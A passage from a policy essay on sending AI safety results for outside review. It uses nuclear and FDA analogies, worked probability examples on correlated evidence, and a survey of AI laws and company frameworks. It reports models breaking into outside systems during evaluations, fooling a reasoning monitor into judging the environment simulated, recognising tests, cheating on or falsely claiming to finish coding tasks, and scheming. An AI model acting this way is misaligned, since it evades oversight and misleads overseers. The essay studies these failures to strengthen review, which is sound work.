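There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate an average *L*. If the worst case is the $1 billion loss in Barrett and colleagues' definition of severe harm, *L* is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. The result with *s* = 0.01 is then worth 500 to review, and any result with *s* above 0.0002 should be sent for review. Nearly every result would meet that threshold, so the formula is no longer a useful cut-off. The panel could still use it to rank results and review the 20 with the largest *r* × *q* × *s* × *L* relative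 to the cost.

The errors also multiply. If *q*, *s* and *L* could each be three times too high or too low, the estimate of 25 could range from about 1 to 675. That range is too wide to settle close cases, but the formula can still separate a result worth thousands from one worth a fraction of a unit. In close cases, a laboratory could follow the FDA's advice on software faults and go by severity alone. Staff would assume that the result might be wrong and consider only how much would depend on it.

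### Translating the nuclear criteria

The eight nuclear criteria can be applied without guessing what decision-makers would do. They apply to changes, and a result isn't a change, so a laboratory that adapted them would have to treat *accepting* the result as the change and compare its baseline document with and without the result. The NRC wrote the criteria for reactors, so the version below is an extrapolation, and it merges the eight into four.

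| Nuclear criteria | Send the AI result up if accepting it would | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new type of accident, or safety equipment that fails with a new result | introduce a kind of failure that the baseline document doesn't cover | Agents that share a task cover up each other's mistakes |
| Accidents or malfunctions more than minimally more likely, or worse | justify a weaker safeguard | One monitor seems to work as well as two |
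| A design limit exceeded or altered | put the model past a threshold, or move the threshold | A cyberattack score above the limit in the framework |
| A departure from a method of evaluation | replace or alter a way of measuring safety | A new grader for a safety test |

The incidents at Anthropic include an example of a safeguard that fails in a new way. The company tested whether its newer offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught the break-ins. They would have missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated. A risk report that allows for random misses by monitors doesn't cover misses caused by the model's own reasoning.

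The nuclear standard of "more than minimal" is difficult to apply to AI. Under the nuclear handbook, radiation doses can rise without review by up to a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the limit. Suppose a framework allows a model to give harmful answers to at most 5% of test requests, and the current model does so for 2%. By the same rule, the rate could rise to 2.3% without review. But on a test of 1,000 requests, a rate of 2% has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, so the laboratory couldn't reliably detect a rise of 0.3 points. It would need nearly 20,000 requests to reduce the standard error to 0.1 points.

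The criteria also depend entirely on the baseline document. At San Onofre, the safety analysis report left out the model of water flow that turned out to matter, and an AI risk report could have similar gaps. A result that only confirms the baseline doesn't meet any of the criteria, no matter how much depends on that result.

The eCFR text of the nuclear rule also covers experiments themselves, which these criteria for results do not. A plant must evaluate any test or experiment that its safety report doesn't describe if it would take equipment outside its design bases or contradict the report's analyses. The Claude models broke into outside systems during evaluations that ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Reviewing the finished results could not have prevented that, so a laboratory might need to sort some experiments before running them.

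### Three results, three tests

The invented laboratory is about to release a new model. Three of this month's results are:

- An audit of 2,000 simulated tasks found no sign that the model deceives users, as the same audit had for the previous model.
- The model scored 12% on a test of chemical weapons knowledge, against a threshold of 60%.
- Engineers replaced the AI grader that scores harmful answers, because the new one is cheaper. On the same answers from the current model, the old grader marked 2.0% as harmful and the new one marks 1.6%. The limit is 5%, and the engineers don't plan to use the new grader until after the release.

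| Result | Decision list | Flip test | Translated nuclear criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of deception | Send | Send | Keep |
| Chemical weapons score | Send | Keep | Keep |
| New grader | Keep | Keep | Send |

Under the decision list, the audit needs prior approval because it goes into the release file. It also needs approval under the flip test, because the laboratory probably wouldn't release a model that it knew to be deceptive. With the earlier numbers and *s* = 0.5, a review is worth 25. Under the translated nuclear criteria, the audit doesn't need approval, because the method and the finding are the same as last time. A company that used only those criteria could keep releasing models based on an audit that no outsider had ever examined.

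*q* is easy to underestimate for a null result like this. The laboratory should use the probability that "the model doesn't deceive users" is wrong, because the release depends on that statement. The narrower statement, "the audit found no deception", is almost certainly true. If the model had deceived users in 0.15% of such tasks, an audit of 2,000 would still have had about a 5% chance of finding nothing. Even that 0.15% bound holds only if real use resembles the audit. Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the break-ins. The audit missed this behaviour because Anthropic had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of being real and no intended solution within its scope. When the company built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

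A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Researchers on Anthropic's alignment blog chose their main audit examples from runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, but said this fell far short of ruling out subtler forms of awareness. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish normal models from one that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in deployment.

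This affects *r* as well. A panel that reran the 2,000 tasks would find no deception either. If reviewers do little more than that, *r* might be 0.1, and the review would be worth only 15 even with *q* raised to 0.3. If they design new tests and reach *r* = 0.5, it would be worth 75. The laboratory should send the result for review in both cases.

The chemical weapons score goes to the panel only because it is in the release file. No plausible error would take it from 12% to 60%, so *s* is tiny. If most of the file consists of results like this one, the panel will spend its month reviewing them.

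The grader is the opposite case. It isn't in the release file and nothing this month depends on it, so neither the decision list nor the flip test sends it for prior approval. But it scores the same model as a fifth less harmful, which would be a non-conservative change of method under the nuclear rule. If a later model would score 5.6% with the old grader, and the new one is lenient in the same proportion, the new score would be about 4.5% and the laboratory would release a model that should have failed. The nuclear rule might have let engineers adopt the new grader without approval if the grader had marked more answers as harmful.

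The flip test would flag the grader for review if the laboratory counted future decisions. If the grader contributes to 60 later decisions, with an independent 1% chance of flipping each, the chance that it flips at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Its review would be worth about 23, nearly as much as the audit's. Staff sorting a thousand results a month are unlikely to look that far ahead, which is a good reason for a separate rule for changes of method.

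The laboratory could therefore use the decision list to find the files that matter, the flip test to choose results within them, and the translated nuclear criteria to catch new failures and new methods outside those files. If the files contain 300 results, ten of which could flip a decision, and the nuclear criteria add another five, the panel receives 15. Some of the results not sent to the panel may matter only in combination, and the selection also depends on who applies the tests.

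The laboratory can do more to pin down *s* than either of the other two unknown numbers. Before running a test, staff could write down the score that would make them hold the release, as the FDA has device makers fix acceptance criteria in advance. Anyone could then see how close the actual score came. If staff can't name a score that would stop the release, either the test isn't decision-critical or they have already decided to release, and the panel would want to know which.

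## Can results that are minor one by one add up to a critical one?

The decision list, the flip test and the translated nuclear criteria all sort results one at a time. A laboratory could apply them correctly and still release a dangerous model, because the release decision depends on the combined evidence from hundreds of lower-tier results. Device makers face a simpler version of this problem when several small changes together require a new 510(k). Engineers can measure the combined effect of those changes, whereas ten favourable results about an AI model may provide ten separate pieces of evidence or little more than one.

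*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, develops this objection most fully. The paper isn't about tiered review, but its argument applies directly, and Chen and colleagues cite it as a limit on their own experiment.

### How sound research can lead to a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether their successors are safe. Many results are combined into an *overall safety assessment*, a judgement of how likely a model is to be dangerous, which could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. The danger they consider is that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

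Some research tasks, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check. Others have no clear criteria for success, and Bowkis and colleagues call these hard to supervise if people's judgement of the answers is systematically wrong. Their first main example is inferring a model's real behaviour from tests. A developer can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as honesty in a test, and somebody has to judge how relevant they are. The second example is combining many results whose uncertainties are linked.

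Training rewards agents for research that human judges approve of. The judges penalise the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Once agents invent their own measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect every result that uses it.

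Recent models misreport their work, at least under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Both models have since been superseded. People can still easily catch many errors of this kind, so the worry is about tasks where they can't.

Scientists usually correct such errors by continuing to experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon it. A developer that releases a misaligned model because of a faulty assessment may not get the chance to correct the mistake. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because much of the experimental work resembles normal science, which people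 have a good record of evaluating. If he is right, an outside panel could trust most individual results. It would still have to combine them, which Bowkis and colleagues say can go wrong even when every paper is correct.

For example, ten papers might each offer evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together they would look reassuring, but all ten might assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. An error in that theory would undermine all ten.

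### Ten small results

Invented numbers make the example clearer. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It will release the model only if that chance falls below 1%. The laboratory's agents then produce ten results, each 1.5 times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each favourable result divides the odds by 1.5.

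- After one result, the odds are 0.25/1.5 = 0.167, which is a chance of about 14%.
- After ten independent results, the odds are 0.25/1.5¹⁰ = 0.25/57.7 = 0.0043, which is a chance of about 0.4%.

The laboratory releases the model, but none of the ten results is decision-critical under the flip test. One result alone leaves the chance at 14%, far above the bar. If staff discard any one of the ten, the other nine still bring the chance down to about 0.6%, which is low enough for release. All ten therefore stay in the lower tier.

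Now suppose all ten results assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, the model would look good whether or not it was misaligned, so the results would provide no evidence either way.

- If the assumption holds, a misaligned model is 1/57.7 = 0.017 times as likely as an aligned one to produce all ten results. If it fails, the two are equally likely to.
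- Averaged over both possibilities, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.017 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.116.
- The odds are 0.25 × 0.116 = 0.029, which is a chance of about 2.8%.

The laboratory should now hold the model back, although nobody has found a mistake in any of the ten results.

A simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is the estimate times the chance that the argument is sound, plus the risk if it isn't times the chance that it isn't. Here that gives 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%. The longer calculation gives 2.8% because the ten good results also raise the chance that the tests don't work, from 10% to about 12%. If the tests worked, a misaligned model would probably have failed some of them.

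| Favourable results | Chance of misalignment if the results are independent | Chance with a 10% doubt about a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 15% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.008% | 2.4% |

With the shared doubt, the chance never falls below about 2.4%, however many results the agents add. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes the same kind of limit in safety arguments for software, including the kind that protects nuclear reactors. If a system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. But if they are only 99% sure that the tests resemble real operation, their doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Further testing reduces only the original 1%, not the doubt about whether the tests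 are realistic.

The 10% is a guess, and changing it could change the decision. With ten results, the chance of misalignment falls below 1% only if the doubt about the assumption is under about 2.3%. Nobody can measure that doubt precisely enough to tell 2% from 4%.

People may be more cautious than this example suggests. One commenter on a LessWrong summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expected people to know that some AI research is poor and to give all of it less weight. The main problem would then be wasted research rather than false confidence. In the example, if staff counted each result as 1.2 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, ten results would leave the chance at 3.9%, and the model would stay in the laboratory. But discounting each result separately doesn't account for a doubt that they all share. Eighteen results would still bring the chance below 1%, and this laboratory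 produces 1,000 a month.

### Who counts linked evidence correctly?

People often take agreement between overlapping sources as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* lists studies of this effect, known as "correlation neglect".

AI models have made the same mistake even when they could recognise that results were linked. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 reports of medical trials, some of which came from the same trial. When asked directly which of two reports was independent of an earlier one, it answered correctly all ten times for each of three medical topics. But when asked in separate sessions to combine the evidence, it counted the second report from the same trial as independent support all five times for each topic. In two further topics, an instruction to group reports by trial cut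 this error from four times in five to none. Five topics is a small sample, but it is worrying for AI-written safety assessments that a model can recognise a link between results and still fail to take it into account.

Some newer models can combine related results correctly when they are told how strongly the results are linked. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, each report 65% reliable, and told them how strongly the errors within a source were linked. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact answer almost perfectly, while two cheaper models did not. Telling the models to count each source only once made the two best ones worse when the reports were independent, because they threw away good evidence. A laboratory therefore can't solve the problem by treating every group of similar results as one.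 It needs to know how strongly the results are linked, and in real research nobody supplies that information.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to. For sources with equally large and equally correlated errors, Shao and colleagues give the standard formula

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of sources and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. By the formula, a hundred such judges would be worth about 2.3 votes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models adopt another system's error more readily if they already found that wrong answer plausible. An AI checker similar to the agent that did the research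 is therefore likely to accept that agent's particular mistakes.

### Sending the combined assessment for approval

The most direct remedy is to treat the overall safety assessment as a result in its own right. It is decision-critical because the laboratory releases the model at 0.4% and holds it back at 2.8%. It would take only one of the panel's 20 monthly slots, though it would probably be the most demanding review.

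The panel could learn something useful without knowing the true correlation. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which two lines of evidence each justify 49% confidence in a claim. Together they justify 74% if they are independent, but anything from 49% to 98% depending on how they overlap. The paper suggests "what if" exercises when nobody knows the overlap. For the ten results, the panel could calculate the chance of misalignment with no overlap (0.4%) and with complete overlap (14%). If both figures were on the same side of the bar, the overlap wouldn't matter. Here they are on opposite sides, so the panel should ask what the results have in common before it approves the release.

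Outside reviewers have already judged combined claims of this kind. In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used some non-public material to examine the whole argument in the February edition and found it inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but the review was only advisory.

A panel that approves the combination still has to trust the lower-tier results behind it, since it can't recheck hundreds of them. It also has no agreed way to combine different kinds of evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests calculating the most confidence that each piece of evidence can support, but leaves open how to combine these limits across, say, attack tests and studies of a model's inner workings. AI assistance may not solve this problem. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems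 argue over a claim until a person has to judge only a single disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate suits a chain of deductions but not a set of linked probabilities, because the total can be wrong even when every step is right.

### Tracking shared assumptions

The laboratory could also record what each result depends on, including the test set, the grader, the AI model that did the work and the main assumptions. If a grader turned out to be faulty, staff could find every affected result at once. They could also see when many results rest on the same assumption and send that assumption to the panel. The assumption would have a large *s* in the routing formula, even though each result that relies on it has a tiny one.

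Reviewing the shared assumption could be the best use of a review slot. If the panel's work cut the doubt about it from 10% to 2%, the chance of misalignment after the same ten results would fall from 2.8% to about 0.9%, and the laboratory could release the model. A thousand more results of the same kind would not lower the chance of misalignment that far.

A record of assumptions would also help the laboratory avoid resting too many results on the same one. Suppose five of the ten results rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently has a 10% chance of being false. The chance of misalignment would be about 1.2%. With six results on each, it would be about 0.8%, below the bar. The benefit disappears if the two assumptions fail together. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a second line of argument raises confidence from 81% to 89% if the two sets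 of assumptions rarely fail together, and adds nothing if they always do. They doubt that full independence is realistic, because one failed assumption suggests that the engineers misunderstand the system more generally.

Staff can only record assumptions they know about. Another LessWrong commenter compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008, when analysts estimated correlations from years in which house prices had only risen. Links can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to interfere with its own training, which would simultaneously undermine every paper that had ruled this out. They add that a group of papers can be linked even if no two of them are, so comparing results in pairs isn't enough. Even known links are hard to present usefully. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had been building an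 interface to display shared assumptions and datasets, but hadn't yet found a version worth using.

### Rechecking the running total

A laboratory could keep a running record of its evidence, as a nuclear plant does of its changes. At set intervals, the panel would start from the last assessment it accepted and recalculate the chance of misalignment, counting every result the laboratory had since put in the lower tier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial model. In this pilot, METR assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one fixed month.

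A fixed interval between reviews can be too long, since the laboratory might produce all ten results and release the model before the next review. The panel could instead review the results each time the estimate halves. In the example, if the results are independent, that would happen after the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth results. Five reviews are a lot for one line of research, but the panel would see the trend when the estimate was at 10%, well before the release decision.

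Frequent checks don't correct a faulty method of adding up results. If the laboratory treats linked results as independent, every running total will be too low, and regular reviews may make people trust those totals more. The total also includes only results that somebody thought relevant to misalignment.

### Condensing the research

A laboratory might ask an AI agent to pick the few papers that matter most and base the assessment on those, because fewer pieces of evidence have fewer links between them. Bowkis and colleagues object that the laboratory then avoids the difficulty of combining many results only by trusting the agent's choice. Self-screening by AI agents has the same problem. If agents choose the 15 results that go to the panel, the panel's approval is only as good as the agents' judgement of what matters, which is hard to supervise.

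Bowkis and colleagues suggest "compactification", in which an agent periodically produces a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent, which sees only the new studies, tries to predict the conclusions of the original research. The accuracy of its predictions measures how well the new studies condense that research. People could check these few studies closely, and an outside panel could rerun them. So far this is only a proposal for further research.

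The score measures how faithfully the new studies reproduce the old conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If all ten original results depended on the model being unable to recognise a test, a condensed study that depended on the same thing would predict them very well. A reviewer with only three studies to read would at least have time to ask whether the model knew it was being tested.

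## What do AI laws and company policies already send to outside review?

No rule in California, New York or the European Union requires an AI developer to get outside approval for a safety result before relying on it. Developers must assess their models, publish summaries and report accidents. Bills before the US Congress would add outside inspectors and a federal power to stop a dangerous model. Almost all of these rules classify models, levels of risk or incidents, rather than classifying research results by how much depends on them.

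### Rules already passed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days and send it a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require them to involve outsiders, and the office can't delay a release.

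A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The fine may encourage vague commitments, because a promise to "consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a fixed test score.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

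The European Union comes closer to outside review. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which it assesses each model before release and sends a "Model Report" to the EU's AI Office. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, a company would run light tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. It would do a full assessment before release and whenever the model or the assumptions behind the risk judgement change materially. It would also reassess its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

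Independent evaluators get access to the most capable versions of the model, including its reasoning and a version with few safeguards. They provide evidence but don't approve releases. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, but companies don't need its approval to release one.

The company can skip the outside evaluators if the new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This saves effort on minor updates, but an undetected fault in the earlier model can carry over to the new one, as with the FDA's 510(k) route.

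### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the most detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like California's law, it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models with less computing power, so some dangerous models could fall outside the bill.

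The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private inspector licensed by the Commerce Department. The inspector could ask for any unredacted records it reasonably needed and would report at least every six months. It would assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which under the bill means that they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The invented panel would review the same kind of overall safety assessment, but before each release instead of on a fixed cycle.

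An inspector that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could order the company to stop releasing, developing or using the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could seek a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

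Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, objects that this bill would not require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. He wants mandatory vetting, either by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body with a $15 million budget, or by licensed inspectors. Developers now submit models to the centre voluntarily and can stop at any time.

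The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company that refused to take part couldn't release its model. However, the bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet or settle what happens if the government objects to a model.

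| Rule | What triggers review | Who reviews | When | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | New or substantially modified model; serious incident | No outsider has to; the state receives reports | At release; up to 15 days after an incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | The state receives reports | Up to 72 hours after an incident | No |
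| EU Code of Practice (in use) | New model; material change; six-month cycle | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Before release and afterwards | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Six-month cycle; new information; incident | Licensed inspector | Continuously, with no check before each release | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Model above a computing threshold | Department of Energy | Before release | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
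| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators' checks; imminent risk | Registered evaluators | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The Speaker signalled that the House wouldn't act on AI before the November election (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but their bipartisan talks had stalled by the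 end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

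Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same casualty and damage figures and the same 72-hour deadline. Critics objected mainly to two differences. The first is that evaluators could certify themselves instead of applying for a licence. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Developers would also hire their own inspectors under the FRONTIER Act, which creates the same commercial pressure, but the government could revoke the licence of an inspector that approved unsafe models.

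The second difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so he thinks it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

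Anthropic has had reason to distrust quick government orders. In June 2026 the government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. A judge might have asked for better evidence, since, according to Sexton, no systematic evaluation had shown that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. Sexton also says that officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

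The FRONTIER Act would give a company its hearing after the order takes effect, whereas Anthropic's draft would involve a court before then. The main question is therefore whether a suspected model stays available during the legal dispute. Both texts require catastrophe to be imminent, and if it really is, waiting for a court is hard to defend. The case for waiting depends on how often officials would wrongly judge catastrophe to be imminent, which a single episode can't establish.

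Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. But he objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, while the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

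For tiered review, the threshold for blocking a model matters more than who can block it. A mistaken evaluation score makes a release look acceptable when it isn't, but it rarely shows that catastrophe is imminent, and neither text would require anyone to catch the mistake before the release.

### What companies send up, and to whom

Anthropic's own executives approve its risk reports, and outside reviews of them are only advisory.

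The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sends findings about a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. It also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

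The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. The company aims to inform the authorities if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company hasn't controlled. The internal review starts only after staff conclude that a model has reached a critical level, so if they wrongly conclude that it hasn't, the governance body may never see a safety case.

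The three companies thus have internal versions of an upper review tier, but they assign whole models or reports to it rather than individual findings. Each company decides when to involve outsiders and whether to follow their advice.

Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of 12 company frameworks in December 2025. They found that companies often left it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Only Anthropic documented something like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies could close these gaps fairly easily by copying one another. One that adopted its rivals' best governance practices would have scored 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. Copying the best practices for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, would have given a score of only 28%. So a company couldn't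 simply borrow good criteria for sorting its results from a competitor.

Companies have since promised more outside checking. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Doing so would fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in audit and board oversight. Lawmakers might eventually turn these steps into law, according to the text, but for now President Trump calls the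 accord "morally binding".

An auditor of controls checks whether a company follows its procedures. The auditor could test whether staff sort safety results by the company's criteria only if the company had put those criteria in writing.

### Where a research finding can trigger review

Findings do trigger a few provisions. Under the EU Code, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include new training or tools, new ways of using the model, serious incidents or near misses, and developments showing that earlier tests don't reflect real use or that the assessment was otherwise materially wrong. That last example is close to the flip test because it depends on how a finding affects an earlier conclusion.

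Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would give inspectors seven days to report to the government and the developer if new information leads them to decide that an earlier favourable finding about the developer is no longer valid. The government could also order a special assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings.

Suppose the invented laboratory releases its model partly because its deception audit found nothing. Three weeks later, its agents discover that the model can usually tell the audit's simulated tasks from real ones. The discovery removes much of the support for the release, so the laboratory should update its Model Report under the EU Code. SB 53 doesn't require a special report, because the laboratory hasn't released a new model and no serious incident has occurred.

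Under the FRONTIER Act, the inspector would have to act, but only after learning of the discovery. The bill's section on inspections gives inspectors access to records on request but doesn't require the developer to volunteer each new finding. Once the inspector learned of the discovery, it would have a week to report. The developer would then have a week to describe its response, and the inspector another week to judge that response. The government would receive both within 21 days of the developer getting the report. The process could take up to four weeks, during which the model could stay on sale unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

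The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless the deception happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it. SB 53 has the same exclusion. This is sensible for incident reports, since researchers would otherwise have to file one every time such a test worked, but it leaves a large class of safety results out of the fastest reporting channel. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a separate bill from June that would make developers report models' dangerous capabilities, so finding such a capability would itself trigger a report.

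Under all of these provisions, somebody may have to report a finding that a model is more dangerous than people thought, while a finding that it is safe triggers no requirement by itself. Evaluators and inspectors may see the reassuring finding during a wider review, but no rule singles out such findings for review when a release depends on them. The AI rules therefore overlook results like the laboratory's deception audit. The nuclear rule, by contrast, is strictest about evidence that makes a plant look safer.

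The FRONTIER Act's rules on changes are the closest counterpart to the nuclear process of sorting under written criteria. The government would write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model and a "material modification" of a safety framework, and developers would apply them. The bill currently defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition is circular until the government writes the criteria, because a company must decide whether it needs an assessment to learn whether it must publish one.

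A material modification includes a significant change in how the company assesses catastrophic risk. The laboratory's switch to a cheaper, more lenient AI grader might qualify. Under the nuclear rule, engineers would probably need approval before relying on such a change. Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would have to publish a justification within 30 days of the change but could use the new grader in the meantime. If its staff decided that the change wasn't significant, they wouldn't have to publish anything.

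## Who should decide which results are critical?

AI developers now choose most of what outsiders learn about their safety research before a release. Tiered review would leave them some of that choice. How much would depend on who writes the criteria, who applies them to a particular result, and who can overrule that decision.

| | Writes the criteria | Applies them to a case | Can overrule the application |
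|---|---|---|---|
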